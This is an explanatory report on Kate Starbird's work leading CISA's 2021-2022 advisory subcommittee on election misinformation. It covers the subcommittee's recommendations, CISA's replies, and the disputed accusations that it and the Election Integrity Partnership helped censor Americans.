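# Kate Starbird and the CISA Advisory Subcommittee on Misinformation and Disinformation

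## How the advisory committee worked and what Starbird did on it

Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher, studies how rumors and false information spread online. From December 2021 to December 2022, she led a small group of outside advisers to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and essential services. The group, formally named Protecting Critical Infrastructure from Misinformation and Disinformation, was a subcommittee of CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. In 2022 it produced two sets of recommendations, nearly all of them about false claims about elections. Critics later accused its members of helping the government censor Americans, a charge Starbird rejects.

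### Why a cybersecurity agency deals with elections

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told the advisory committee at its first meeting that the agency leads on federal cybersecurity and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power, water and banking, according to the meeting's minutes (CISA, 2021). Private companies own and operate the vast majority of that infrastructure, so CISA depends on their cooperation.

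Elections came under this heading on January 6, 2017, nearly two years before Congress created CISA, when Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, made election infrastructure a formal priority for the department's help. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure*, Johnson (2017) included polling places, storage facilities, vote-counting sites, voter registration databases, voting machines and the systems that report results. Many of the state and local officials he had consulted opposed the designation. He wrote that it did not mean a federal takeover or regulation of elections, and that the department would assist only those officials who asked. Easterly took the same position in June 2022, when she told the advisory committee that the federal role was to support states and localities, not to run their elections (CISA, 2022).

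Johnson's list covers only buildings, equipment and data, not rumors. The argument for CISA's interest in rumors is based on their effects. A false claim about voting hours can keep people from the polls, and Starbird told the June 2022 meeting that false claims about the election process had led to death threats against election officials. Critics later disputed how far that reasoning justifies a cybersecurity agency's involvement.

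### From crisis rumors to deliberate falsehood

Starbird came to study misinformation through her research on disasters. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Kate Starbird* (2023), a transcript of a day's questioning by congressional staff, she described her doctoral work at the University of Colorado on how people use social media in emergencies such as the 2010 Haiti earthquake. She and online volunteers turned tweets into live maps. She uses "rumor" to mean unverified information that spreads through informal channels and may turn out to be true. Rumors thrive in crises because people are anxious and lack information.

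One case from that period shows how her research later changed. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a volunteer sent Starbird an article in which two scientists predicted that the ocean floor would collapse and send a tsunami ashore. The volunteer wanted to know whether she should move in with her daughter for a few months. Starbird doubted the article but did not realize where it came from. She recognized it as Russian disinformation only years later, when she went back through the data.

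Starbird began studying rumors in their own right around 2013, and by 2015 or 2016 her team was finding people who spread falsehoods on purpose. The team had already mapped the online argument over Black Lives Matter when Twitter identified accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation whose staff posed as Americans. Starbird's group checked those accounts against its map and found them on both sides of the argument. The team also studied a campaign with Russian, Iranian and Syrian government elements against a humanitarian organization in Syria. In 2019 she co-founded the university's Center for an Informed Public, and in 2020 her team joined the Election Integrity Partnership, a research collaboration on election rumors that was separate from the subcommittee.

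Starbird had never worked in government. Easterly first emailed her in the fall of 2021. When Easterly asked her to lead the "MDM" subcommittee, Starbird had to ask what the letters meant.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

MDM is the government's abbreviation for three kinds of harmful information, which the subcommittee defined in its June 2022 report. Misinformation is false information that is not necessarily spread to deceive. For example, on Election Day 2020, voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, saw Sharpie ink bleed through their ballots and concluded that their votes would not count. The county had designed the ballots so that bleed-through did not affect the count, but the voters believed what they were telling each other.

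Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose for a strategic aim. In 2020, Democratic voters received threatening emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Researchers at Stanford traced the emails to an Iranian operation.

Malinformation may be based on fact, but the person using it takes it out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. In September 2020, a real photograph circulated that appeared to show discarded ballots in Sonoma County, California. It showed empty envelopes from the 2018 election, and anyone who knew that and still presented it as evidence of fraud in 2020 would have been spreading malinformation.

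The terms overlap. The captions on the Sonoma photograph were false, so the same post could also be classified under another term. Starbird found "malinformation" murky and tried to keep the term out of the subcommittee's work. She also differed from CISA on disinformation. If someone passes on a planted story in good faith, CISA calls it misinformation from that point on, while Starbird still calls it disinformation and considers the person an unwitting spreader. She called the difference semantic, but it affects how cases are counted, since most of the people who spread a successful disinformation campaign may believe it.

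### The rules for outside advisers

Congress provided for the advisory committee in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and DHS (2023) dates its establishment to June 25, 2021. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the committee has at most 35 members, all experts from outside CISA. Members serve without government pay, and CISA's director appoints them and can remove them at any time.

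A recommendation begins when the director sets a task, though a majority of members may also take up a matter of their own. A subcommittee gathers evidence and writes a draft, which the full committee debates and votes on. The director then answers in writing, and the agency carries out whatever the director accepts.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside panels that advise federal agencies, also applies. CISA's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Bylaws* (2021) set out how the committee must comply. CISA must announce a meeting of the full committee in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least 15 days ahead. A CISA official attends and keeps minutes, and CISA publishes the minutes of open meetings. CISA may close a meeting only on grounds the law allows, and must announce the closure and the reason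 in advance. At least one meeting a year must be open.

Every quarterly meeting of the committee in 2022 had a closed session and a public one, according to its chair and vice chair, Fanning and Green (2022), in *Cybersecurity Advisory Committee 2022 Annual Report*. For the committee's first meeting, CISA's *Notice of Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021) scheduled a classified briefing on cyber threats in the morning and open discussion in the afternoon. For the June 2022 meeting, CISA's *Notice of Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) reserved the closed session for sensitive discussion of vulnerabilities and agency priorities, and scheduled the debate and votes on recommendations for the public session.

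### The meeting of December 10, 2021

Easterly raised the subject of false information in the public half of that first meeting, and the minutes cover it in one paragraph. The minutes paraphrase the speakers and contain some mistakes (the June 2022 set places Maricopa County in Georgia), so their wording is weak evidence of exactly what was said.

Starbird said that disinformation had risen dramatically in recent years, that people had used it in 2020 to undermine the US election system, and that it had made crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic harder for governments to handle. She proposed teaching people to care whether what they share is true. Bobby Chesney of the University of Texas doubted that this would work, since bad habits of that sort harden into bias, and thought that working with the social media platforms might be the best approach. Alex Stamos, a security consultant, and Marene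 Allison of Johnson & Johnson complained that government agencies were very bad at using their own authority and channels to counter disinformation. Allison proposed that CISA write a playbook for agencies on how to respond.

Easterly then recommended assignments. She named Starbird as lead of the subcommittee, with four other members of the advisory committee:

- Suzanne Spaulding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute
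- Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare
- Alicia Tate-Nadeau of the Illinois Emergency Management Agency
- Vijaya Gadde, an executive at Twitter

The last two people on the list were CISA officials, Geoff Hale and Kim Wyman, a former Republican secretary of state of Washington. Chesney, Stamos and Allison went to other subcommittees, so the member who had spoken in favor of working with platforms was not on this one. Gadde, who worked for a platform, was on it, and her membership later attracted attention.

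By May 2022, according to CISA's *Subcommittee Factsheet*, Prince had moved to the group on cyber hygiene, the basic security habits of companies and individuals. Starbird, Gadde, Spaulding and Tate-Nadeau remained. The fact sheet omits Wyman and Hale, but it lists only advisory committee members for this group, so they may still have been taking part. Starbird told the House Judiciary Committee that Wyman and Hale came when they could and explained how CISA worked, but she did not count them among the subcommittee's four members.

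### Evidence, drafts and votes

The subcommittee's task was to evaluate and recommend ways of countering false information about critical infrastructure that would "fit within CISA's unique capabilities and mission." Easterly added a list of questions about how CISA should define and carry out its work in this area. Members talked about false evacuation advice after an earthquake, rumors that set off bank runs, and panic buying of gasoline after a pipeline hack. According to CISA (2022), by the full committee's meeting on March 31, 2022, they had settled on elections as a blueprint for other fields. The midterm elections were coming in November, and Starbird had heard election officials at conferences call misinformation the hardest part of their jobs. Starbird said the subcommittee did not discuss COVID-19, which she had mentioned in December.

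From about February or March until September 2022, the subcommittee met online for an hour every two weeks, often with only a couple of its four members present. Gadde was busy, Tate-Nadeau missed many sessions, and Starbird said she and Spaulding did most of the work. They questioned three or four outside experts, each for about half a meeting. One was probably Stephen Richer, the Republican recorder of Maricopa County, who described misinformation as his day job and elections as his night job. Another, Laura Dehmlow of the FBI, explained what the bureau did about foreign and criminal actors. Starbird also spoke briefly with Jameel Jaffer, a First Amendment scholar, about the limits on what government may do. CISA staff drew up agendas with Starbird and wrote the notes, but she said they played no substantive part in the discussions.

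She drafted the June report, mainly with Spaulding and with some help from Gadde. They did this work in private. Under the bylaws, a subcommittee's discussions, outlines and drafts are working papers that stay confidential until the subcommittee brings its proposal to the full committee. Secrecy at this stage is normal for such panels, and it meant that outsiders saw the finished advice without the reasoning and discarded ideas behind it.

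CISA has to publish any proposal before the meeting at which the committee votes on it. More than half of the members must be present, and a proposal passes with a simple majority of those present. Members may not vote by proxy or email. On June 22, 2022, Starbird presented the first set of recommendations in Austin, Texas, while reporters from the Washington Post, Politico and CNN and staff from both houses of Congress listened by phone. On September 13, with Starbird absent, Spaulding presented the second set at an online meeting. The committee approved both sets unanimously. CISA noted that no member of the public had asked to comment at the June meeting, and CISA (2022) noted the same of the September meeting.

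By Fanning and Green's count, the subcommittees together met 94 times in 2022 and sent Easterly 48 recommendations. The full committee usually voted unanimously, and it approved every set of recommendations that came to a vote in June and September. Its approval is therefore little evidence of how closely the other members had examined Starbird's proposals.

The committee has 14 days after a vote to send its report to the director, who must reply within 90 days of receiving it. In the reply, the director must include a plan for carrying out each recommendation they agree with and give reasons for any disagreement. Easterly told the September meeting that she would finish her reply to the June recommendations by October 6.

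The CISA director can reject any of the advisory committee's recommendations. The statute and bylaws give the committee no power over CISA or social media companies, and members may not speak for the agency. Starbird told the House Judiciary Committee that the recommendations were "not orders or anything else." She also said that the subcommittee had tried to stay within the law and had trusted CISA to notice if a proposal did not. That left CISA to check the legality of the proposals when Easterly decided which to accept.

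## What the subcommittee recommended in 2022 and how CISA answered

In its two 2022 reports, the subcommittee advised CISA to manage false claims as a risk to elections and other critical functions, and to help election officials answer them with accurate information. CISA agreed to provide much of the help for election officials. But it limited the work to foreign influence and election infrastructure, and refused to act against the people behind false claims or to build its own means of detecting those claims.

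### The June report

The members wrote that CISA should take "a similar risk management approach" to false information as it already takes to cybersecurity, according to the text reprinted in *The CISA CSAC* (2022), an article in the security publication OODA Loop. A company that manages cyber risk assumes some attacks will succeed, so it identifies its most critical systems, makes them harder to attack and prepares to recover when a defense fails. An election office could do the same by identifying the false claims that could do the most damage, publishing accurate information before they spread and having an answer ready when one does.

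The analogy has a weak point. A security team can block malicious software without asking whether it is true, but a claim about an election may be true or partly true, and the First Amendment also protects much false speech. The members wrote in their introduction that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to interfere with Americans' speech, and that they had designed the recommendations with the government's "limited role" in mind. But that passage gives CISA's staff no test for telling a lawful response from an unlawful one.

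The subcommittee wanted CISA to look well beyond voting. Its list covered false claims that undermine elections, the courts, the financial system or public health, that provoke violence, or that hinder emergency response. All of these harm something the country depends on, so the list would include rumors that set off bank runs but not false rumors about celebrities.

The recommendations were narrower than this list. The members limited them to misinformation and disinformation about election procedures and results, and left other critical functions for possible later reports. They also put off malinformation because it raised its own challenges.

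Election officials had asked for the help. The subcommittee members wrote that officials in small jurisdictions often lacked the training and resources to find and answer false claims. According to CISA's minutes, Starbird told the June meeting that officials of all political parties wanted this work done.

### Four lines of work

The report divided the work into four parts, and the Sharpie rumor in Maricopa County shows how they differ.

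The first part was resilience, the public's general ability to withstand false claims. Starbird proposed a broad awareness campaign, including civics education, to help people recognize such claims and understand why they should not pass them on. She said this fit CISA's work on cyber hygiene. The campaign would aim at voters' habits, so it would not need to address specific claims, such as those about Sharpies.

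The second was to prepare for false claims that officials can predict. Starbird wanted CISA to direct people to trusted sources, especially local election officials. For example, Maricopa County could have explained before Election Day that ink bleeding through a ballot would not affect the count, and CISA could have sent voters to that explanation.

The third part, rapid response, was for claims already in circulation. Once voters began posting about their ballots, CISA would have pointed them to the county's answer. Starbird said CISA should respond openly and "should not prescribe any messaging," so the county would have written the answer itself.

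In the last part, Starbird said CISA should identify, communicate about and respond to "actor-based" threats, in which an identifiable person or group is behind the false claims. That would have covered the Iranian emails sent in the name of the Proud Boys, but not the Sharpie rumor as long as only sincere voters were spreading it. This part was the vaguest of the four because "respond" could mean warning the public about an operation or trying to stop it, and the minutes do not make clear which Starbird meant.

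The subcommittee proposed grants to outside groups, funding for research, and metrics. According to OODA Loop, the research was to assess the impact of false claims and how well CISA's own efforts worked. Both are hard to measure. CISA could count how many people saw a correction, but it could not tell from that count whether the correction changed anyone's mind or how many voters would have stayed home without it.

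Tate-Nadeau and Spaulding spoke in support of the report. Tate-Nadeau stressed that it was meant to give election officials tools to develop their own practices. The minutes record no objection from any other member before the vote.

### The September report

The second report, of September 13, 2022, was shorter and dealt mainly with foreign threats. The members saw reasons to expect that adversaries such as Russia and China would again try to interfere in the 2022 and 2024 elections, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication. Before the unanimous vote, one member, Ted Schlein, suggested that CISA drop the words "mis- and disinformation."

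Most of the advice was about getting information from federal agencies to the people who run elections. An intelligence agency may learn of a foreign plan to spread false results in a particular county without the county clerk hearing about it. The subcommittee proposed that CISA work out what election officials needed to know with the council through which federal, state and local officials coordinate election security. They would express those needs as intelligence requirements, which tell agencies what to collect information about. CISA would also work with the intelligence agencies, including the FBI, to give those needs priority. The members wanted the resulting information to reach the many local election offices as well as the secretaries of state.

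The report also covered the courts, which help secure a peaceful transfer of power by settling election disputes. The subcommittee asked CISA to make sure courts receive relevant information about foreign hacking and disinformation. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to include foreign activity against courts in their election priorities. The public documents contain little evidence of this threat. The members wrote that courts "may be" the target of an intensified campaign. Spaulding told the meeting that courts had already become a significant target, but CISA's minutes include no example.

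The subcommittee also recommended that CISA share best practices based on recent research, along with templates that local officials could adapt. It suggested grants for the many local offices that needed help setting up a website. A voter who hears that the polls close early needs an official page to check. The members argued for a national effort because a foreign campaign is likely to use similar tactics and messages in several places, so one template could serve many counties.

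The September report gave CISA a smaller role in dealing with foreign actors than the June report had. The members wrote that the intelligence agencies were likely to know the most about foreign adversaries, and that CISA's job was to pass that knowledge promptly to election officials.

### What the reports asked of social media platforms

The subcommittee did not ask CISA to seek the removal of posts in either report. The June report proposed that CISA meet with social media platforms and that the platforms become more transparent. It also included them in a proposed workshop on Election Day. The September recommendations contain no requests to or about the platforms. The minutes of the September meeting mention CISA's "far-reaching platform," but the phrase refers to the agency's own communication channels.

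Under the September advice, CISA would have passed information from intelligence agencies to election officials and courts. In its earlier practice of switchboarding, CISA forwarded information from election officials to the companies that could act on a post. The September report neither recommends nor advises against switchboarding.

The June wording is more open to dispute. A meeting with a company can serve many purposes, and the passages on rapid response and actor-based threats left CISA to decide much of the method. Critics later read those passages as allowing pressure on the companies. The two texts are strong evidence of what the subcommittee formally requested, but they cannot show what its members discussed in private or how CISA dealt with the platforms.

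### CISA's two replies

CISA answered the June report on November 28, 2022, more than seven weeks after the date Easterly had promised and 20 days after the midterm elections that the advice was meant to help with. Easterly's answer to the September report, *Formal Response to September 2022 Recommendations* (Easterly, 2023), is dated March 1, 2023, about two months past the 90-day limit even if the committee took its full 14 days to send her the report.

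The item numbers in the table come from CISA, which numbered the advice of several subcommittees in one sequence.

| Item | What the subcommittee advised | Decision | CISA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply of November 28, 2022** | | | |
| 4–10 | The June report, in seven items | One accepted, five partially accepted, one declined | Limited the work to foreign influence and election infrastructure; ruled out countering actors; declined to build its own detection capacity |
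| **Reply of March 1, 2023** | | | |
| 25 | Share information with state and local election officials | Accepted | Will help identify intelligence requirements; will share with local officials "where authorized and appropriate" |
| 26 | Inform courts of foreign hacking and disinformation; make threats to courts an intelligence priority | Partially accepted | Will work to inform courts and can argue for the priority, but cannot guarantee it |
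| 27 | Share current best practices for countering false information | Partially accepted | Will continue to publish guidance and give training, but does not provide grants for this |
| 28 | Ensure a national effort to share insights, tools, training and templates | Accepted | Will continue to work with government, universities, civil society and companies |
| 29 | Pass intelligence on foreign activity to election officials promptly; adapt tools and training to foreign operations | Accepted | Will help intelligence agencies and election officials share information, "as appropriate" |

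The restriction to foreign influence changed the June advice considerably. The subcommittee's definitions of misinformation and disinformation do not depend on where a claim comes from. Under CISA's version, the Iranian emails would qualify, but the Sharpie rumor, which spread among Arizona voters, would qualify only if a foreign actor took it up. Easterly had signaled this emphasis before the written replies, in CISA's press release on the September meeting, where she welcomed advice on protecting election infrastructure from "foreign malign disinformation."

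The boundary between foreign and domestic claims is less clear in practice, because foreign accounts can repeat a rumor that began in the United States. A county can also use a good template for answering false claims wherever they began. The restriction matters more for which threats CISA investigates or publicly identifies than for the general guidance it gives election officials.

CISA also set aside most of the June list, including false claims about banks and public health, by confining itself to election infrastructure. It made a partial exception for the courts in March, when Easterly agreed to support efforts to make them more resilient to foreign disinformation, as part of CISA's infrastructure work on government facilities.

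CISA's two other refusals limited what it could do about a false claim even within elections. It ruled out action against the actors behind such claims, which was the most open-ended part of the June advice. It could still help a county correct a false statement about voting hours, but it would not take on the group that had planted the statement. Without its own detection capacity, CISA would also have to rely on others, such as election officials and intelligence agencies, to report a claim before it could respond.

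Easterly told the advisory committee in December that CISA had fully or partially accepted nearly all of the committee's first 24 recommendations, according to CISA (2022). But CISA had fully accepted only one of the seven June recommendations from Starbird's subcommittee.

Full acceptance did not necessarily mean that CISA would do anything new. In four of her five answers in March, Easterly described work that CISA would "continue." For item 27, she gave the example of a series of guides to disinformation tactics that the agency had published in English and Spanish the previous October. She marked all five items "ongoing" and gave no completion dates. In the same memo, she set target dates in 2023 for most of another subcommittee's advice on systemic risk.

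This makes the subcommittee's influence hard to establish. OODA Loop credited it with a public announcement that CISA and the FBI issued in October 2022. The agencies advised voters to rely on state and local election officials for information about voting and results, and to check reports of compromised voting systems against several reliable sources. Starbird had recommended something similar in June. But OODA Loop gave no evidence that her group shaped the announcement, and CISA had not formally answered the June report before the announcement came out.

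### The Election Day workshop

In June 2022, the subcommittee suggested that CISA hold a workshop called "What to Expect on Election Day." It could prepare people for ordinary features of an election that look suspicious to outsiders. For example, the leader in a close race may change overnight because some counties count mail ballots late, and people who do not expect this may take it for fraud.

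The written proposal included social media platforms among the participants. At the June meeting, Starbird described the event more narrowly, as a place for election officials to share best practices with one another. The difference matters to the later dispute because platform employees who understood the counting schedule would be less likely to mistake a normal delay for a scandal, but they could also use that knowledge when deciding which posts to label or remove.

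CISA's two accounts of what followed do not match the proposal or each other. The November memo refers to a briefing for the media. According to CISA, at the December 6 meeting a week later, Easterly listed a "What to Expect on Election Day" workshop with state and local election officials as one of at least two recommendations the agency had completed. The briefing and the workshop may have been the same event. Neither account mentions social media platforms. The workshop is good evidence that CISA acted on the subcommittee's advice, but it does not show that CISA carried out the part involving the platforms.

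At the same December meeting, Easterly announced that the subcommittee would stand down because it had completed its task. Fanning and Green wrote that she had already asked in October for a "strategic pause" in the subcommittees' work to settle priorities for 2023. In June, Starbird had said that her group would take up more challenging questions, and its report had allowed for later advice on malinformation and on critical functions other than elections. The group disbanded without publishing that advice, nearly three months before Easterly answered its second report.

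## The accusation of censorship and the evidence on each side

On June 26, 2023, twenty days after congressional staff questioned Starbird, the House Judiciary Committee released a Republican staff report called *The Weaponization of CISA*. The report accused the agency of colluding with technology companies and "disinformation" researchers to censor Americans. It mentions Starbird 41 times, according to the Washington Examiner's *DHS-tied ‘misinformation’ researcher personally advised Big Tech on content moderation* (2024).

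Critics often treat three separate activities as one:

| Activity | Who did it | When | What they sent | Starbird's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subcommittee's advice | Four outside advisers, with CISA officials attending | December 2021 to December 2022 | Recommendations to CISA's director | Led it |
| The Election Integrity Partnership | Stanford, the University of Washington and, in 2020, two other core organizations | 2020 and 2022 elections | Reports of posts to social media companies; public analysis | Helped lead the Washington team; declined to send posts to companies |
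| Switchboarding | CISA staff | 2018 and 2020 elections | Election officials' reports of false posts, forwarded to social media companies | No known part |

An article from the newsletter Racket, which The Informer Post reposted, confused the subcommittee with the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force, a team of CISA employees that sent Twitter many reports about posts during the 2020 election. Starbird's subcommittee did not exist until December 2021.

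The critics have a better argument about who served on the committee, and it would hold even if the subcommittee never sent a post to anyone. CISA was a partner of the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. Starbird worked on the project, and Alex Stamos, who organized it, later joined the advisory committee with her, though not her subcommittee. Gadde was an executive at Twitter, which received the project's reports. So people who had reported or moderated posts in 2020 were later advising the government, partly in private, about false information.

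### The Election Integrity Partnership

Stamos, then head of the Stanford Internet Observatory, proposed the project to Starbird in early July 2020. The other core members were Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. The project's researchers looked for claims that misled people about when or where to vote, encouraged fraud or violence, or undermined trust in the election without evidence. They excluded claims about candidates. Starbird told the House Judiciary Committee that the project therefore did not analyze the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

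About 120 people took part, many of them students working in shifts. Someone who found a rumor opened a "ticket," a shared online form where analysts added links and data. An analyst who thought a post broke a platform's rules could refer it to a manager, who decided whether to send it to the company. Outside partners could submit tickets too, but Starbird estimated that about 70 percent came from the project's own researchers.

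Starbird's team at the University of Washington measured how rumors spread and published its findings. She remembered working on only two or three tickets during the election. The organizers invited her to join the managers who reported posts to companies, but she refused because she thought the companies should do their own moderation and did not want to do it for them for free. She did not recall objecting to the reporting in any other way, and she stayed in the project.

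Committee staff showed her a document that attributed "content tagging and takedowns" to the project's industry relationships. She agreed that the project had led to labels on posts and some account suspensions, and that its published analysis had helped shape the platforms' new election policies. As she understood it, the companies decided for themselves how to respond to the reports, usually chose labels when they acted, and sometimes did nothing.

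Starbird believed that analysts had learned to say a post broke a rule without asking for its removal, but she had not seen the messages and acknowledged that some analysts might have written something else. The House Homeland Security Committee said in *Chairmen Green, Bishop Uncover New Evidence of DHS, Big Tech Collaborating to Censor Americans* (2023) that some of the emails it had uncovered explicitly mentioned a desire to take content down. It called the process "censorship laundering." The companies were free to refuse, but whoever sent them a post that broke their rules presumably wanted them to act on it.

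The project flagged far fewer tweets than some critics claimed. The journalist Matt Taibbi wrote that it had gotten nearly 22 million tweets labeled. That figure is the size of a research dataset of 21,897,364 tweets and retweets, about two-thirds of which the researchers found through keyword searches. Stanford counted 2,890 tweets that the project had identified as possible violations of Twitter's rules. That count understates the reach of the reports, because thousands of people may have retweeted a single reported post. About 5.9 million items in the dataset were tweets listed in tickets or retweets of them, but the researchers did not send every ticket to a company.

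Republicans also accused the project of targeting conservatives. Starbird said it had found more false claims on the right without looking for them there, partly because Donald Trump promoted the idea of widespread fraud and then lost. She had told her students that if he won, she expected them to work just as hard on false fraud claims from the left. By her account, the Democratic National Committee took part and the Republican National Committee declined an invitation. The project may have found more false claims on the right because the right spread more of them, but Starbird's assurances do not rule out bias in what 120 people chose to report.

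CISA's part in the 2020 project is less clear. Starbird understood that the agency mainly received information, such as the finding that Iran was behind the Proud Boys emails, and never submitted posts for analysis. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, could submit them. CISA has given it millions of dollars, and it runs an information-sharing center for election officials that House Republicans called the government's "external censorship arm," according to the Washington Examiner. Starbird said she did not know how the nonprofit was funded. Her denial that CISA sent posts therefore does not rule out that the agency acted indirectly, through an organization it supported. Trump appointees ran both CISA and DHS at the time, so the arrangement did not begin under the Biden administration.

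Starbird said the 2022 version of the project, which coincided with the end of her year on the subcommittee, did not work with CISA at all and sent platforms only three items, each involving possible violence at the polls. One was a false claim that someone had made a bomb threat at a school near a polling place to scare off voters. The work still had federal money behind it, through a National Science Foundation grant shared by the two universities. But the reporting almost stopped, which is odd if the subcommittee was meant to help the Partnership get more posts removed. Starbird said that for future elections she wanted everything the researchers produced to be public, so that company employees would read the same reports as everyone else.

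She was also in contact with the platforms outside the project, and estimated that she had spoken with them 12 to 15 times since about 2017. In the summer of 2020, she published a graph showing how fast a false claim from Trump's account had spread before Twitter acted. Someone at Twitter emailed her about its new policy, and she replied that the policy was not working fast enough. In 2024 she told the Washington Examiner that she had never consulted with platforms on moderating specific posts or accounts, and had never communicated with them as part of her work for the Partnership or the advisory committee. The Twitter exchange is a borderline case because it began with a specific claim but, by her account, was about how quickly the company enforced its policy.

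### CISA's own reports to companies

Switchboarding, unlike the Partnership's reports, put a government agency directly in touch with the companies about particular posts. A CISA spokesman acknowledged that the agency had done this in 2018 and 2020, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *DHS ‘Misinformation’ Panel Dismissed Concerns Over Speech Crackdown As ‘Bad Faith’*. The spokesman also said that CISA had never censored domestic political speech and did not ask companies to remove content. The claim that CISA did not ask for removals is consistent with switchboarding only if forwarding a complaint does not count as asking. Critics answer that a company may feel pressure to act on a complaint from part of the Department of Homeland Security.

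In July 2023, Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that CISA identifies the disinformation tactics of hostile states. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) rejected that defense in a letter the next month, describing CISA's actions as part of "censorship-by-proxy." Mayorkas's description is too narrow to cover CISA's earlier work. Many of the reports CISA passed to Twitter came from state offices, such as those in Colorado and Connecticut, and until early 2023 the agency's website listed domestic actors among the sources of false information, according to The Informer Post.

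Starbird said she was not aware of having worked directly with federal officials on misinformation before she joined the advisory committee. She did know by August 2022 that the government was talking to platforms about certain threats. In an email that month, she told the other members that CISA could best help by identifying threats and informing state and local officials.

She later said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *DHS Panel Courted Left-Wing Agents To Aid In ‘Misinformation’ Crackdown* that the government should not flag posts for platforms to moderate unless they are illegal, encourage crime or violence, or belong to a foreign influence operation. Those exceptions would cover false voting hours and the Iranian emails, but not the Sonoma County photograph, which she thought the Partnership would have reported to platforms in 2020. Her limit applied to government, however, and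 the Partnership's researchers were not government employees.

### Domestic speech and a Twitter executive

Much of the evidence about the subcommittee comes from emails and notes that the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, obtained through a public records request.

The critics are right that the June 2022 report covered Americans' false claims as well as foreigners'. Spaulding had urged Starbird not to concentrate only on foreign threats, according to meeting notes quoted by the Washington Examiner. Starbird answers that researchers often cannot tell foreign accounts from domestic ones on social media. Her team had mistaken the Russian accounts in its Black Lives Matter study for American ones. She also denied that the subcommittee wanted CISA to decide what was true, since the agency would have referred people to local officials. That answers the charge that CISA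 would have become an arbiter of truth, but its staff would still have had to decide which American claims needed a response.

Gadde's membership was a legitimate concern even if she never discussed individual posts. She was Twitter's chief legal officer, had played a key role in its suppression of the laptop story, and was helping to advise an agency that dealt with her company. According to Starbird, Gadde's role on the subcommittee was small, and neither of the two articles based on the records quotes members discussing the removal of a particular post.

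The subcommittee did discuss what platforms should do in general. According to notes of a meeting on March 1, 2022, Kim Wyman of CISA passed on a Stanford study's recommendation that companies stop promoting people who spread false information. Starbird described Wyman's role as explaining how the agency worked, but passing on this recommendation goes further than that. When staff asked Starbird whether she agreed with it, she said how society should intervene was still an open question.

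According to the same notes, Starbird suggested that the subcommittee might help "define the narrative" for a "whole of government" approach. She told the House committee she had no idea what she had meant, and thought "whole of government" might have come from the notetaker or another member. She had received the notes for review but had probably not read them closely. An unclear paraphrase is poor evidence of a plan to control public debate, though her failure to correct it makes it harder to dismiss.

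The records also show that the members planned to consult outside groups, most of which the Daily Caller News Foundation described as left-wing. Gadde proposed a list that included the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers and which conservatives accuse of blacklisting them. The members also considered the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free speech online, and the libertarian Cato Institute. Starbird said very few of these conversations took place and that she remembered none with the groups on Gadde's list. The news service found no sign that any of them had joined a formal meeting.

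### The Disinformation Governance Board and malinformation

On April 27, 2022, while the subcommittee was working on its first report, DHS announced the Disinformation Governance Board, which was to coordinate the department's work on MDM. Critics compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Mayorkas paused the board in May and asked two former officials, Michael Chertoff and Jamie Gorelick, to review it. They concluded that the department did not need it. The subcommittee was older than the board and separate from it, but its members worried that the public would link the two.

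On May 17, Starbird wrote to Spaulding and Gadde about whether to include malinformation in the report. She said that stolen material leaked for strategic reasons was technically malinformation, but that "unfortunately current public discourse" seemed to accept it as "speech." She thought using the term might invite bad-faith criticism, but avoiding it would leave out an important part of influence operations. She asked whether they should "bend into a pretzel" to deal with such attacks or stand their ground. Spaulding wanted to stand firm.

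This is the most damaging of the published emails. Newspapers regularly publish true information from leaks, including leaks by people with political motives, and Starbird appeared to regret that the public accepted this practice. She was considering whether CISA's work should cover such material, though she did not propose that the agency suppress it.

The email also complicates her testimony that she found the term "malinformation" murky and tried to avoid it. The members did leave malinformation out of their June proposals. But according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Spaulding still thought it was part of CISA's mission and recommended the narrower wording because it was easier to defend, and the others eventually agreed. Starbird told the news service that the term was too broad and ill-defined, and would also have been an easy target for critics. In her testimony, she gave only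 the first reason and did not mention that in May she had seen a case for using the term.

On May 20, days after Mayorkas paused the board, Spaulding emailed Starbird that it was only a matter of time before someone noticed the subcommittee and asked about its work. House staff quoted the email in *The Weaponization of CISA*. The surrounding notes suggest that the members were mainly worried about timing, although the email alone reads like the remark of someone with something to hide. The members discussed asking Easterly how to tell key members of Congress about the group before its report came out. They also acknowledged that some criticism of the board was in good faith, including concerns about partisanship and free speech. CISA had already named the subcommittee's members in public minutes, and Starbird presented the report in an open meeting a month later.

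The outcry affected what the subcommittee published. Its members dropped a planned recommendation on "privacy and social listening" because they feared it would overshadow the rest. "Social listening" probably meant using software to search social media for particular words. An earlier draft had also said that CISA should "maintain awareness of activity" across social media platforms. In March 2023, Starbird's center at the University of Washington said that the subcommittee had never advocated monitoring and had deliberately left the question out because it was beyond the group's capacity. The June report did not ask CISA to monitor social media, although it asked the agency to detect false claims. But the center gave only part of the reason for the omission. The published notes do not show whether the dropped recommendation would have encouraged social listening or restricted it.

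### Why the subcommittee ended

Easterly ended the subcommittee in December 2022. CISA's explanation was that the subcommittee had "successfully answered" the questions she had given it. When House staff asked Starbird why it had disbanded, she said she did not know, then recalled Easterly saying that the work was over and the midterms were done. In the article reposted by The Informer Post, Racket's writers linked the decision to public concern about censorship.

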